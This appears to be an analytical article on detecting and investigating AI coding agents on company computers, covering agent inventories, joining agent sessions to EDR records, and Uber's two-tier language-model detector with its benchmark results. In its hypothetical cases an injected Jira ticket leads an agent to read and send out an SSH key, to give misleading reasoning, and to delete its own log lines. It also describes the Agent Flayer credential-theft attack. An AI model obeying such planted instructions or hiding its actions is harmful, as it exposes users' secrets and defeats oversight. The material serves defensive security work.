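Defender counts each combination of a user, a device and an agent type as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has a single entry. This keeps the list short, but the number of entries measures how widely people have adopted a tool, not how much they use it.

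For each agent, Microsoft records the version, process, user and device, and when Defender first detected the agent and last updated the entry. The entry can also show connected MCP servers and whether an "auto-approve" setting is on. For a security team deciding what to look at first, this setting matters more than the version number because it affects how much the agent can do before anyone checks.

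Discovery starts automatically on Windows machines that meet the requirements, which include running Defender Antivirus in active mode. According to the June documentation, the feature supported only discovery and investigation and did not raise alerts. Shteinberg said security teams could write their own rules using the feature, for example to raise an alert when a new agent with a risky configuration appears on a privileged user's device.

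Defender also maps what each agent could reach. In one of Shteinberg's examples, ChatGPT Desktop has no cloud permissions of its own but runs on a machine whose user has an Amazon account with access to stored data and encryption keys. The map shows what ChatGPT could reach through that account, not whether it has ever used it.

Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about discovering agents that have no product name. Defender lists 60 agent types, compared with Agent Detector's 39 tools, but it would still miss an employee's own Python script unless it has another method that Microsoft hasn't described.

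CrowdStrike looks for a wider range of software. CrowdStrike (2026) said in March that its AI Discovery feature finds AI applications, agents, model runtimes, MCP servers and editor extensions as they run. The feature adds details of each machine's privileges, connections and closeness to critical systems. The company also uses domain name lookups recorded by its sensors to find online AI services that employees use without approval. These lookups provide the kind of continuous record that Agent Detector lacks, although CrowdStrike described them as a way to find online services, not home-made agents.

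Falcon Guardian's inventory also lists models, tools and skills (packaged instructions an agent can load for a particular task). In late November, CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* still listed discovery of agents on Linux as "coming soon", which supports the company's September press release over the blog post that included Linux.

SentinelOne makes the broadest claim. According to Help Net Security, the inventory in Singularity ADR covers "every agent, tool, skill, connector, and MCP server", whether approved or not, and shows its permissions and the employee behind it. SentinelOne's launch material doesn't explain how the product would find an agent with no name or installer. Given the results for Canale and Soulis's synthetic agents, the claim to cover every agent is hard to believe without a test. A customer could easily run one by leaving a harmless script like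 A02 on a laptop and checking whether it appears in the inventory.

A list of skills and MCP servers is useful even if the list of agents is incomplete. Two developers may both use Claude Code, but one may have connected it to a production database and the other to nothing. Cisco's open DefenseClaw tool also lists agents, models, MCP servers, skills and packages. Cisco's *AI Discovery* describes separate confidence scores for what an item is and whether it is present. Agent Detector similarly gives a confidence rating for a tool's identity and separately reports whether the tool is active, recently used, installed or present only as leftover folders.

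Even an "active" agent may not be in use. When Canale and Soulis scanned with administrator rights, they found background services belonging to Claude Desktop and Codex that run whether or not anyone opens the application. A manager could easily mistake the raw list for a record of who was working with AI.

Network products can build part of the same list. Canale and Soulis object that a network device can't tell which process opened a connection, and can't observe a laptop outside the company network or a model running locally. The objection about processes is weaker if the network product also has software on the laptop. Microsoft's Global Secure Access, which inspects internet traffic, can trace an agent's traffic to the user, device and process, and can discover local agents on machines with its client installed.

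In this product, Microsoft classes an agent as shadow if nobody has registered it with the company's identity service for agents. On a separate page for administrators, it defines shadow AI as tools that people use without the IT department's awareness or approval. An agent that is approved but unregistered could therefore be shadow under the first definition but not the second.

Some organisations combine network and endpoint discovery. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) uses CrowdStrike's inventory alongside a Cloudflare network dashboard. Staff filter the dashboard for AI applications and then for MCP servers, and adjust its default 24-hour period to suit the assessment. *Discover and assess AI agents*, from the identity company Okta, lists CrowdStrike Falcon as the source for agents and MCP servers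 running on local machines, so an agent that Falcon misses will also be missing from that part of Okta's list.

### How much shadow AI there is

The available figures suggest that unapproved AI is common, but none measures how many unapproved agents run on company computers. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis cite, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. In the 2025 survey that found 44% of employees breaking their employer's rules on AI, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. Most of these people were probably using chatbots rather than agents.

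IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches found that one in five had a breach involving shadow AI, and that only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. Because the study covered only organisations that had been breached, the share of all companies that have had such a breach may be much lower.

Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them and two or more AI coding environments in 43%. Many of these tools may have been approved. Snyk also estimates that security teams know of roughly a third of the AI in their organisations. That estimate comes from customers of Snyk's own discovery product, so it excludes any AI the product missed.

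CrowdStrike reports that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. This is good evidence that agents are active on its customers' machines, but not that they were unapproved or did anything wrong, since a lead is only something for an analyst to look into.

Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make shadow IT, meaning all the technology a company hasn't approved, grow much faster. An agent can write scripts and set up automations, and some of these can call a model and create more. They put this into a simple model:

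Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here X is the number of unapproved scripts, tools and automations in month t, and A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ new items a month. The organisation retires a share δ of the items each month. A share φ of the items can act as agents, and each of those creates σ more a month. If σφ exceeds δ, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

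With the paper's illustrative values, δ is 0.05 and σφ is 0.10, so the existing stock grows by 5% a month before employees add anything. If the organisation raises δ to 0.15 by finding and removing more items, the total levels off at ten items per employee, which is ten times the level in the version of the model without agents. Better discovery would therefore help but not solve the problem.

The weak point is σ, because Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often such automations create others without a person involved. They also don't claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. If σ is close to zero, as it may well be in most companies today, employees may still accumulate many unapproved tools, but the total won't grow exponentially.

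### Telling the user

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, it shows the user a notice that lists the tools and links to the company's AI policy. The user must tick a box before closing the notice. The program records that someone accepted it but does not block anything, and it shows the notice again at every scan while the agent remains.

By contrast, Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, describes discovery scans that run silently and says "end users are not notified or affected". Users do see a notification on the device when Defender blocks an agent's activity, Shteinberg writes. An employee might use an unapproved agent for months and get a notification only when Defender blocks something.

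Most of these users probably mean well, so a notice telling them about the policy could solve the problem without a block or a disciplinary meeting. Canale and Soulis also worry that blocking pushes people towards personal devices, which the company can't monitor. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment included no users, so nobody yet knows whether people who see the notice stop using the agent.

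A false alarm from Agent Detector also interrupts an employee who did nothing wrong, whereas one from a silent scan takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. People who see the same window every hour will probably learn to click through it. The acceptance record doesn't prove that anyone read the notice, because another program running under the user's account could create the same record.

Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent trial, so that a company can find false alarms and complete its list of approved tools before it interrupts anyone. So they object more to scans that stay silent permanently than to silent scans in general.

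The law may require a company to tell employees about the scans whichever approach it chooses. EU data protection law requires employers to inform employees about the data they collect. In France, an employer must also tell employees about a device before using it to collect personal information about them. A pop-up that appears after the scan comes too late to meet this rule, so the company has to explain the monitoring before it installs the program. Companies in France with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before they introduce a way of monitoring staff.

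Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or file contents, which limits what an employer learns from it. But an hourly record of active tools adds up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis therefore treat how long to keep the records and who may search them as part of the system's design.

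## Linking what an agent was asked to what it did

An inventory can show that Claude Code is on a laptop and has access to Jira, but not why it opened an SSH key. To find out, an analyst needs both the agent's session and the computer's events. The session contains the user's prompt, the model's replies and reasoning, and each tool call with its result. The events, which EDR already collects, cover processes, files and connections. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne claim to link the two, while Uber's published system uses only the session.

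### A ticket summary and an SSH key

Suppose the Jira ticket that the assistant summarizes in Li and colleagues' example contains a hidden instruction to steal the user's SSH key. The assistant might follow it in ten seconds with two shell commands, using `cat` to print the key and `curl` to send it to an outside address.

EDR would record that the assistant started a shell, that the shell ran `cat` on a private key file, and that `curl` then contacted an unfamiliar address. A good detection rule might catch this even if it wasn't written for AI agents, because few legitimate jobs print a private key and then contact an unfamiliar server. But if the assistant read the key with its built-in file tool, there would be no `cat` process, only a file read by a program that routinely reads files.

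The session would contain the request for a summary, the text of the ticket and both commands. A reader would notice that summarising a ticket doesn't require an SSH key. But a session contains only the commands the model requested and the output it got back. If the hidden instruction had been to run a script, the session might contain just one harmless-looking line, whatever the script did.

| Question | EDR alone | Session alone | Joined record |
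|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user want? | Unknown | A ticket summary | A ticket summary |
| Where did the instruction to read the key come from? | Unknown | The ticket, if the log keeps tool results | The ticket, if the log keeps tool results |
| What read the key? | `cat`, started by the assistant's shell | The command the model requested | The requested command and the process it started |
| Where did the key go? | The address `curl` contacted | The address in the command | Both addresses, which should agree |
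| What else did the programs do? | Their child processes, files and connections | Only what they printed | All of this, tied to the user's request |

The last row would have mattered in an exercise Uber ran. The attacker added a custom shell tool to an assistant, then told the agent to download and run a Python program, supposedly to test a sandbox. Uber's system detected the attack from the session, which showed that the agent had tried to download and run a program. Finding out which files such a program opened would require event records from the computer itself.

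Li and colleagues also reproduced Agent Flayer, an attack that the security company Zenity Labs had published. A malicious email automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a user's Cursor assistant read the ticket, it opened local configuration files and sent credentials to an outside server. The system flagged the injected prompt, the access to credentials and the outgoing data. This controlled test shows that the session contained enough evidence to detect the attack, but Uber already knew about the attack, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would catch a new one.

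### Matching the two records

To build the joined record, a product must match processes to tool calls. This is easiest if the session includes the process ID of the assistant or its shell. Operating systems reuse process IDs, so the product also needs the computer's identity and the process's start time. It can then follow the process tree and attach every descendant to the session.

Without a process ID, the product has to infer which process a tool call started. It can look for a process on the same computer, under the same account, that started within a few seconds of the call and has the same command text. The product will miss commands that start slowly if this time window is too short, but if the window is too long, it may attach a command the developer typed to the agent's session.

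| Key | What it is for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Process ID and start time | Tying a tool call to one process and its descendants | Two assistants run `npm test` at the same moment, and nobody can tell which process belongs to which |
| Computer | Choosing the right machine | The product confuses a developer's laptop with the same developer's desktop |
| User account | Separating people who share a machine | One person's command ends up in another person's session |
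| Session ID | Grouping a prompt with the tool calls that followed | The analyst knows which assistant acted, but not which request it was working on |
| Time | Ordering events and narrowing the choice | The assistant ran a command five times, and only one run did damage |

Agents make matching by time harder because they produce so many log events. CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) reports that a typical employee might produce 50 to 100 log events in two hours, and an agent 10 to 20 times as many. The agent would then average one event every 4 to 14 seconds, so a window of a few seconds will sometimes contain several possible matches.

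Even a process ID can fail to link an action to the agent that caused it. If an agent schedules a script for midnight, the system's scheduler starts it and becomes its parent, so the process tree no longer leads back to the agent. The product would have to match the script the scheduler ran to the file the agent wrote earlier. File edits inside a code editor can also be hard to trace to a particular conversation, because one editor process may be working on several at once.

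Matching a command to the wrong prompt can do more harm than finding no match, because the analyst may blame the wrong person instead of continuing to look for the right prompt.

### Uber's ADR Sensor

Uber's sensor reads files that coding assistants already save on the computer. Claude Code keeps text files with one structured record per line, Cursor uses a small local database, and Cline, which runs inside a code editor, writes a set of files for each task. The open-source version, *ADR Sensor*, also covers Codex, the Warp terminal and the agent mode of Claude Desktop.

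The sensor has a separate parser for each assistant, which reads that assistant's files and converts them to a common format. It then links scattered log entries to rebuild the session in order, from the prompt through the model's reasoning and tool calls to the results. It also lists the MCP servers and installed Python and JavaScript packages that the agent could have used. It sends all of this to a central system for analysis.

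When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, the sensor ran on company MacBooks and had reached more than 7,200 of them, and Uber was processing over 10,000 sessions a day. Li and colleagues have since said that Uber collects data from more than seven coding tools on macOS, Linux and Windows, but the open-source documentation lists only macOS and Linux.

The paper describes links between entries in the agents' own logs, but no link to EDR events. Such a link would be difficult to make from the open-source version's sample record. The record includes a session ID, a computer name, a username, the project folder and the arguments of each tool call, but no process ID. It has a single timestamp for the whole session, which can last for hours, and individual messages have only a sequence number. Anyone matching this record to EDR events would therefore depend mainly on the text and order of the commands.

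The sensor adds little load because it runs once an hour for 0.182 seconds on average, or less than five seconds a day. But at that interval it cannot stop anything. An event at a random moment waits half an hour on average before the sensor collects it, and then the central system has to analyse it. In the ticket example, the attacker would have the key long before the next run.

By the time Uber's system reported a leaked credential, the credential had often already left the company. The reports were still useful because Uber could ask the team that owned the credential to replace it. To prevent leaks, Uber added hooks that check prompts before the assistant sends them.

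Another vendor, Swif, has a sensor that collects session logs every 15 minutes by default. This cuts the average wait to seven and a half minutes, which is still too long to stop a theft that takes ten seconds.

### CrowdStrike's Agent Graph and SentinelOne's Unified Storyline

Agent Graph is the part of Falcon Guardian that links an agent's session to events on the computer. CrowdStrike says it combines the Falcon sensor's record of processes and files, inspection of AI traffic entering and leaving the computer, and hooks inside supported agents. It is meant to let analysts trace a suspicious action to the prompt behind it and check whether related activity affected other systems.

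In its September press release, CrowdStrike promised a causal chain from the prompt to "every downstream system action", but in a blog post the same day it limited the claim to "supported agents". The narrower claim is easier to believe because the hooks work only inside agents that CrowdStrike supports.

CrowdStrike's technical document *Claude Code Collector* describes hooks that record the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the result afterwards. Each record includes the session ID, username, working folder and any tool name. The hooks don't capture the model's replies, its extended thinking or the context of subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. An analyst would therefore have the request for a ticket summary and the command that read the key, but none of the model's text in between.

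The documentation is much less clear about how CrowdStrike matches these records to processes. Claude Code sends them straight to CrowdStrike's servers, with no installed program in between to add a process ID. The username comes from a setting on the computer that the user may be able to change. CrowdStrike's *Next-Gen SIEM* lists the user, the application, the source address and the start and end times among the fields in its prompt events, but no process or device identifier. Another CrowdStrike documentation page says that the records do include device information and that customers can correlate them with endpoint data.

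CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* says only that analysts can trace an event to a particular Claude Code session and user. That is enough to find the conversation, but not to prove which process a tool call started. Guardian may well use identifiers that CrowdStrike hasn't published, but until the company explains them, the causal link between a tool call and a process is only the company's claim.

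Network inspection could provide a better link. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Endpoint Collector* describes how the sensor inspects AI traffic from desktop programs, command-line tools and browsers. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told CSO Online that EDR can show which application is talking to which model. That information would tie a conversation to the assistant's process, though the product would still have to match each command to a tool call.

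SentinelOne's equivalent is Unified Storyline, part of Singularity ADR. According to Help Net Security, it puts the user's request, the assistant, the MCP server that supplied the tool, and the resulting file or process in one graph. A related feature, Agent Traces, sends every agent event to SentinelOne's data store, where customers can search it and write detection rules. These capabilities are also only claims, since the launch announcement doesn't explain how the product matches the records or handles a missing key.

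A customer could test either product by having two Claude Code sessions on one laptop run the same command at nearly the same time. If the product links each process to the right prompt, it probably has a reliable key for matching them, but if it mixes them up, it is probably matching by user and time.

### Activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine

An agent's instructions can't be linked to its actions if the sensor receives no record of those actions, which is the problem with Claude Cowork's virtual machine. A sensor on the host can detect that the virtual machine is running, but not that a program inside it has opened a spreadsheet of salaries.

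CrowdStrike (2026) said that Anthropic made it possible to install the Falcon sensor inside Cowork on Windows and Mac, while CrowdStrike built and tested the installation, real-time protection and updates. A product that joins the records must treat Cowork's virtual machine as a separate computer, because the same process ID can refer to different processes in the virtual machine and on the host.

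The announcements leave some doubt about how much of this works today. CrowdStrike (2026) listed running the sensor inside Cowork as available, but a separate list of new developments included extending Guardian to "virtualized agents including Claude Cowork". The release about the integration carried a warning that it discussed unreleased features. Customers should therefore ask whether the sensor will install and which Guardian functions work inside the virtual machine.

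Session data may be easier to collect than process data. According to its documentation, Swif's sensor reads local audit files for Claude Desktop's agent mode, including Cowork. These files could supply the prompts and tool calls without a sensor in the virtual machine, but they would not provide an independent record of what programs did there.

The approach also depends on the agent's maker allowing the sensor in, as Anthropic did for Cowork. Another maker might refuse or might not have been asked. An employee who sets up a private virtual machine for an unapproved agent is even less likely to install their employer's sensor in it.

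### Problems with the agent's own log

Some agents don't keep a log. Hanah-Marie Darley, co-founder of the agent-security company Geordie AI, told CSO Online that having logs "is often a bigger step than people realize". A homemade script records only what its author chose to record, which may be nothing. EDR can still record the script's processes, but if the script kept no log, there is no session record to link them to.

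Other coding agents keep session logs but can overwrite parts of them when someone replays an earlier session, according to CSO Online. The article recommends copying logs to a separate, write-protected store. Uber's hourly collection copies the logs, but it misses anything an agent writes and overwrites between two runs.

An attacker could also tamper with the log. Claude Code can normally edit its own session files, so an injected instruction could cause it to delete the relevant lines unless a sandbox or another control prevented this. EDR might record the change, in which case an analyst would at least know not to trust the log.

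Logs can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. OpenAIDR, a beta project that builds on Uber's parser, found that Claude Code's transcripts and MCP connection logs don't record when a tool call was interrupted. If a developer stops the assistant halfway through deleting the wrong folder, these logs won't show that the command was cut short, so an investigator has to use events recorded by the computer to find out which files are gone.

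Parsers for these files need continuing maintenance because assistants save the files mainly for their own use, and their makers can change the layout in any update. Uber needs a parser for each assistant, and an outdated one could skip new kinds of entry without anyone noticing. Hooks have a similar weakness. CrowdStrike's documentation warns that Claude Code may send tool content in a format the collector can't read, which produces an error. The error makes the failure visible, but the record still has a gap.

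Li and colleagues treat the model's stated reasoning as evidence of how the agent interpreted the prompt and planned its actions. This evidence needs particular caution because the reasoning is text the model generated, and it may not describe what caused the next tool call. For example, an agent following a hidden instruction might write that it is "checking the connection settings" before it opens the key.

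Li and colleagues removed several parts of their detector in turn to measure the effect of each, but they never removed the logged reasoning, so they didn't measure how much it contributes. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead, while relying more on the prompt, the tool calls and the computer's events. In the ticket example, those three records are enough to show that something went wrong, whatever explanation the model gave.

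### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

A joined record contains what people typed, which makes it both useful and sensitive. Developers paste source code, customer data and passwords into prompts. Uber found hundreds of serious credential exposures of 26 kinds in its agent sessions, so a company that stores such sessions may be building a large collection of secrets.

Uber uses automated scanning to remove secrets from the stored data "where possible". Scanning can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and it won't remove an employee's account of a health problem. Uber also encrypts the data in transit and limits access to security staff who need it. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

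Uber keeps the records for 13 months, which would come to about four million sessions at 10,000 a day. Old records help when a company discovers an intrusion long after it began, but Li and colleagues don't explain why Uber chose 13 months rather than, say, three. Keeping records longer also gives an attacker, or a curious member of the security team, much more to read.

CrowdStrike lets customers choose whether the Claude Code collector logs full content or only metadata. Its SIEM also has a view that leaves out prompts, responses, source addresses and the sensitive values AIDR detected. The full log can contain the sensitive data the product is meant to protect. In one of CrowdStrike's sample entries, AIDR blocked a tool call containing a US Social Security number, and the entry shows the full number.

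Storing only metadata would be much less intrusive, but it would defeat the purpose of the joined record. An analyst could see that Claude Code used its shell tool, but not that the user had only asked for a ticket summary. One compromise is to keep full prompts for a few weeks and metadata for longer, though this leaves weaker evidence about older incidents.

The sensor can also collect sessions from before it was installed. On its first run, Uber's open-source version reads the previous two weeks of sessions by default and can be set to read the entire history, while Swif's includes up to 14 days. An employer that announces the monitoring on the day it installs the sensor could therefore collect prompts that employees wrote before they knew anyone would read them.

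## Deciding whether an agent's action is harmful

Even with a record that ties each process to a prompt, someone has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. Uber processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, far more than its analysts could read, so software has to pick out the few they should review. The software can apply fixed rules, compare an agent with its own past behaviour, or have a language model read the session.

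### Fixed rules

A fixed rule takes an event, a prompt or a tool call and outputs a match or no match. A good rule could catch the SSH key theft in the Jira example. Rules are also fast and use almost no compute, and an analyst can see exactly why one fired.

Rules work best when their target has a fixed form. Uber's check for credentials in prompts looks for known patterns and for strings with unusually random characters, which generated keys tend to have. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 different strings the check identified in hundreds of thousands of sessions were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. This figure doesn't show how many credentials the check missed. It would probably miss a password such as `summer2026`, which matches no known pattern and isn't very random.

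Rules have more trouble when harm depends on context. If an agent opens the wrong customer's file, nothing in the file's name or contents marks the action as a mistake. A security team can write broader rules to catch more of these cases, but those rules also interrupt more ordinary work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of guards that block agents' changes to computer infrastructure, cites formal rule monitors that catch most attacks but also fire on 29.3% of benign runs.

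### Comparison with usual behaviour

A behavioural baseline is a statistical profile of what an agent normally does, such as which tools it calls, which folders and addresses it uses, and how much data it sends. The product scores new activity by how unusual it is compared with the baseline. If a developer's assistant has not opened an SSH key in three months, opening one while summarising a ticket should score high even if no rule covers SSH keys.

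This method suits agents with narrow jobs. An agent that files invoices every night does much the same thing each time, so a connection to a new address stands out. A coding assistant does whatever the developer asks, so its folders, tools and servers may all change at once when the developer moves to a new project. In an interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, SentinelOne's product chief said that agents are "going to behave differently every time." Corde was explaining why reviewing an agent's prompts and instructions isn't enough, but the same variation makes a baseline harder to learn.

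Unusual behaviour may also be harmless. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes a research system for detecting anomalies in agents' behaviour, distinguishes implausible tool results with no harmful intent behind them from results crafted to manipulate the agent. Either could make an agent behave unusually, and an anomaly score alone wouldn't show which was the cause.

Harmful behaviour can look normal. An assistant that uploads files to a cloud store every day can upload the wrong file without changing its pattern. If an agent is already following hidden instructions while a security product learns the agent's baseline, the product will treat the resulting behaviour as normal.

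### A language model that reads the session

A language model can take in the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and output a verdict with a reason. Its main advantage is that it can compare the action with the request, as an analyst reading the Jira session would, without needing a rule or a record of the agent's past behavior.

The judging model can assess only what the session contains, so it may miss what a downloaded script did after the agent ran it. It also reads the attacker's text, so a poisoned ticket could claim that the security team has approved access to the key, and the model might accept this just as the agent did.

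How well a model detects harmful actions depends heavily on which model is used and how it reads the session. *ASEval* (2026), which describes an automated security test for agents, tried two small safety models that label each turn of a conversation safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard caught only 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs and gave false alarms on 2.7% to 5.2% of benign conversations. Llama Guard 3 gave few false alarms but caught 2.7% to 5.6% of harmful runs.

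One likely reason is that individual steps in an attack can look innocent. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization's draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) advises testers to evaluate the whole chain of events because an attack may look malicious only when they view the steps together. For example, reading a configuration file and making a web request are both routine, but an agent can combine them to send the file's contents to an unknown party.

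| Method | What it takes in | What it outputs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Events, prompts or tool calls | A match or no match | New attacks, and actions that are wrong only in context |
| Behavioural baseline | Current activity and the agent's history | A score for how unusual the activity is | Harm that fits the usual pattern, or that began before the baseline |
| Language model | The session, sometimes with company information | A verdict and a reason | Actions outside the session, and attacks whose text misleads the model |

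### Uber's two-tier detector

Uber's ADR relies mainly on language models. Reading every session closely would be slow and expensive, so a cheap first pass decides which sessions need a closer look. This copies how security teams often work, with junior staff sorting alerts and specialists investigating the serious ones.

In the first pass, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the session using a short, fixed prompt. It looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving credentials or permissions, changes of role, and steps that are harmless individually but risky in combination. The prompt favours caution, so the model should close only clearly benign sessions and escalate anything doubtful.

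In the second pass, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 investigates what remains. It can look up three kinds of information through MCP servers and chooses which it needs:

- The source code of a tool, which shows what the tool does as opposed to what its description claims.
- Threat intelligence, meaning notes on known attack techniques and how to recognise them.
- Company policy, including a check for whether an action breaks it.

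For the ticket summary, Claude might read the Jira tool's code to check that it only fetches tickets, look up the signs of a hidden instruction, and check whether an assistant is allowed to open SSH keys. A generic safety model would have none of this information.

Some of the threat intelligence comes from analysts, and the rest comes from a program called the ADR Explorer, which attacks the detector before Uber deploys it. One agent in the Explorer invents variations on known attacks, another runs them in a sandbox, and a third writes up the useful ones for the detector to consult. Li and colleagues score each attack with this formula:

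F = ε × σ × τ^α

Here ε is how far the attack progressed, σ is how natural it looked, and τ is how much damage it could do. Uber sets α to 1.2, which gives potential damage slightly more weight. The highest-scoring attacks survive and produce new variants. The share that survives, multiplied by the number of variants each survivor produces, must be less than one, which guarantees that the pool shrinks and the Explorer eventually stops. It may still miss the most dangerous attacks.

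Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may try to influence either pass. They keep the prompts and model versions fixed, and rerun their benchmarks before changing either. These precautions should show whether an update has made the detector worse, but they won't necessarily stop a new persuasive sentence in a ticket from influencing it.

### Results on ADR-Bench

Uber built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, to test the detector. It has 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 benign, with an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques, and some violate company policy but aren't attacks in the usual sense. Li and colleagues adapted some tasks from older benchmarks and used GPT-4 to generate new benign ones.

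One evaluation compared Uber's ADR with three published detectors. ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 learned attack patterns and sends ambiguous cases to Claude Sonnet 4. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check behaviour against 47 security policies. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a small safety model with simple rules.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | Benign tasks flagged, of 260 | Cost per task | Average time |
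|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

Uber's ADR was clearly the most accurate of the four detectors on this benchmark. For the other three, most alerts were false. ADR still missed a third of the attacks, and because the benchmark has only 42 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is wide, from about 52% to 79%.

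The detection rate of Uber's ADR varied widely with the attacker's aim. It caught all five attempts to bypass security controls, all four to disrupt operations, 13 of 19 to gain initial access and run something, and five of nine to corrupt data or the agent's reasoning. It caught only one of five cases of permission abuse, in which an attacker exploits or exceeds the access an agent has been given. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is worrying because coding assistants normally have all of their user's permissions. There is also less reason for a detector to flag an action that the agent has permission to take.

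Li and colleagues then removed parts of the detector one at a time. They mostly published scores, not counts, but the counts in this table fit those scores.

| Version of Uber's ADR | Attacks caught | Benign tasks flagged, of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without the first pass | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without source code | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Without threat intelligence | 24 of 41 | 2 |
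| Without company policy | 27 of 40 | 0 |

One or two attacks seem to have dropped out of some runs, since the totals are 40 and 41. Access to source code still seems to have helped, because the detector without it caught fewer attacks and gave more false alarms. Company policy made almost no difference. Li and colleagues think this is because most attacks in the benchmark were obviously unsafe even without it.

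The first pass, which is supposed to close only clearly benign sessions, apparently dismissed several real attacks. Removing it raised the detection rate from 66.7% to 80.5%, though some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs of a language model. The first pass also settled only 40.7% of the tasks and sent the rest, about 179, to the second pass. At most 42 of those were attacks, so it escalated at least 137 of the 260 benign tasks.

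Without the first pass, the cost rose from $0.024 to $0.031 per task and the average time from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. If a session costs as much as a task, 10,000 sessions a day would cost $310 instead of $240. The extra $70 is a small price for catching more attacks. The false alarms matter more, because a rate of two in 260 would produce about 77 a day, and somebody has to look at each one.

### A second benchmark, and how far to trust the first

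Li and colleagues also tested Uber's ADR on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection that other researchers built, with 38 malicious and 55 benign tasks. ADR caught all 38 attacks and flagged three benign tasks. The paper's summary reports this as three false alarms out of 93 tasks, but only the 55 benign tasks could produce a false alarm, so the rate is 5.5%. ADR caught a larger share of attacks on AgentDojo than on Uber's own benchmark, where it raised no false alarms.

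LlamaFirewall's results varied even more, from 37 of 38 attacks caught on AgentDojo to 8 of 42 on ADR-Bench. A buyer who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the product. AgentDojo tests only prompt injection, whereas ADR-Bench also includes attacks such as replacing one tool with another of the same name.

Uber's detector had some advantages on ADR-Bench. The same team built the detector and the benchmark, and adapted the three competing detectors to run on the benchmark. The detector's threat intelligence is organised around the same list of techniques that the team used to create the attacks, but a real attacker might use one that isn't on the list. Uber has released the benchmark and the detection framework, so other researchers can check the results and add their own attacks.

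The models are also old for this field. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. Newer models might judge sessions better, but agents and attackers have newer models too. The benchmark results therefore don't show how well the same design would work now.

### Half of the production alerts were false

In everyday use at Uber, the detector sends suspicious sessions to analysts, who labeled 34% of the alerts true and malicious, 17% true but non-malicious, and 49% false. Credential exposure was the most common kind of true alert. The malicious label seems to cover accidents too, since Li and colleagues describe many of the exposed credentials as inadvertently shared.

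The true but non-malicious alerts came mainly from Uber's own security staff, who were attacking its systems to test them. The detector correctly identified what these sessions contained, but it had no information about whether the person was allowed to do it. Li and colleagues suggest considering the user's role as well, but an attacker who took over a tester's account would then get the same leniency.

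The 49% false-alarm rate in production is compatible with the benchmark's zero because the two percentages measure different things. The benchmark figure is the share of *benign tasks* that the detector flagged, while the production figure is the share of *alerts* that were wrong. If Uber's analysts received 100 alerts from 10,000 sessions and 49 were false, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of sessions. Uber hasn't published the number of alerts, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual share of sessions wrongly flagged.

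Attacks are also much rarer in production than on ADR-Bench, where nearly one task in seven is malicious. Li and colleagues describe most kinds of attack as "exceedingly rare" in real use. When attacks are rarer, the same detector produces fewer true alerts, so false alerts make up a larger share of the total.

Harmless work is also harder to judge in real use than in a benchmark. Most false alarms at Uber came from sessions with a lot of context, such as an agent analysing many files in a large codebase. The code may contain test passwords, commands that delete data, and comments about security, all for good reasons. A benign task that GPT-4 wrote for a benchmark is unlikely to include as much material that looks suspicious.

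Li and colleagues add that many of the sessions labelled false alarms were cautious escalations of complex work that analysts later found benign. The explanation is reasonable, but analysts still had to spend time reviewing those sessions. Uber says it uses a setting that favours precision to keep false alarms manageable, so a more sensitive setting would probably give analysts more to review.

The production figures also omit attacks that the detector missed, because analysts label only alerts and a missed attack produces none. To estimate how many attacks were missed, analysts would have to examine a random sample of the sessions that the detector closed without an alert.

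### From 260 benign tasks to 10,000 sessions

The benchmark result of zero false alarms in 260 benign tasks is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true false alarm rate up to about 1.2%. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of benign tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 260 tasks, 3/260 is about 1.2%.

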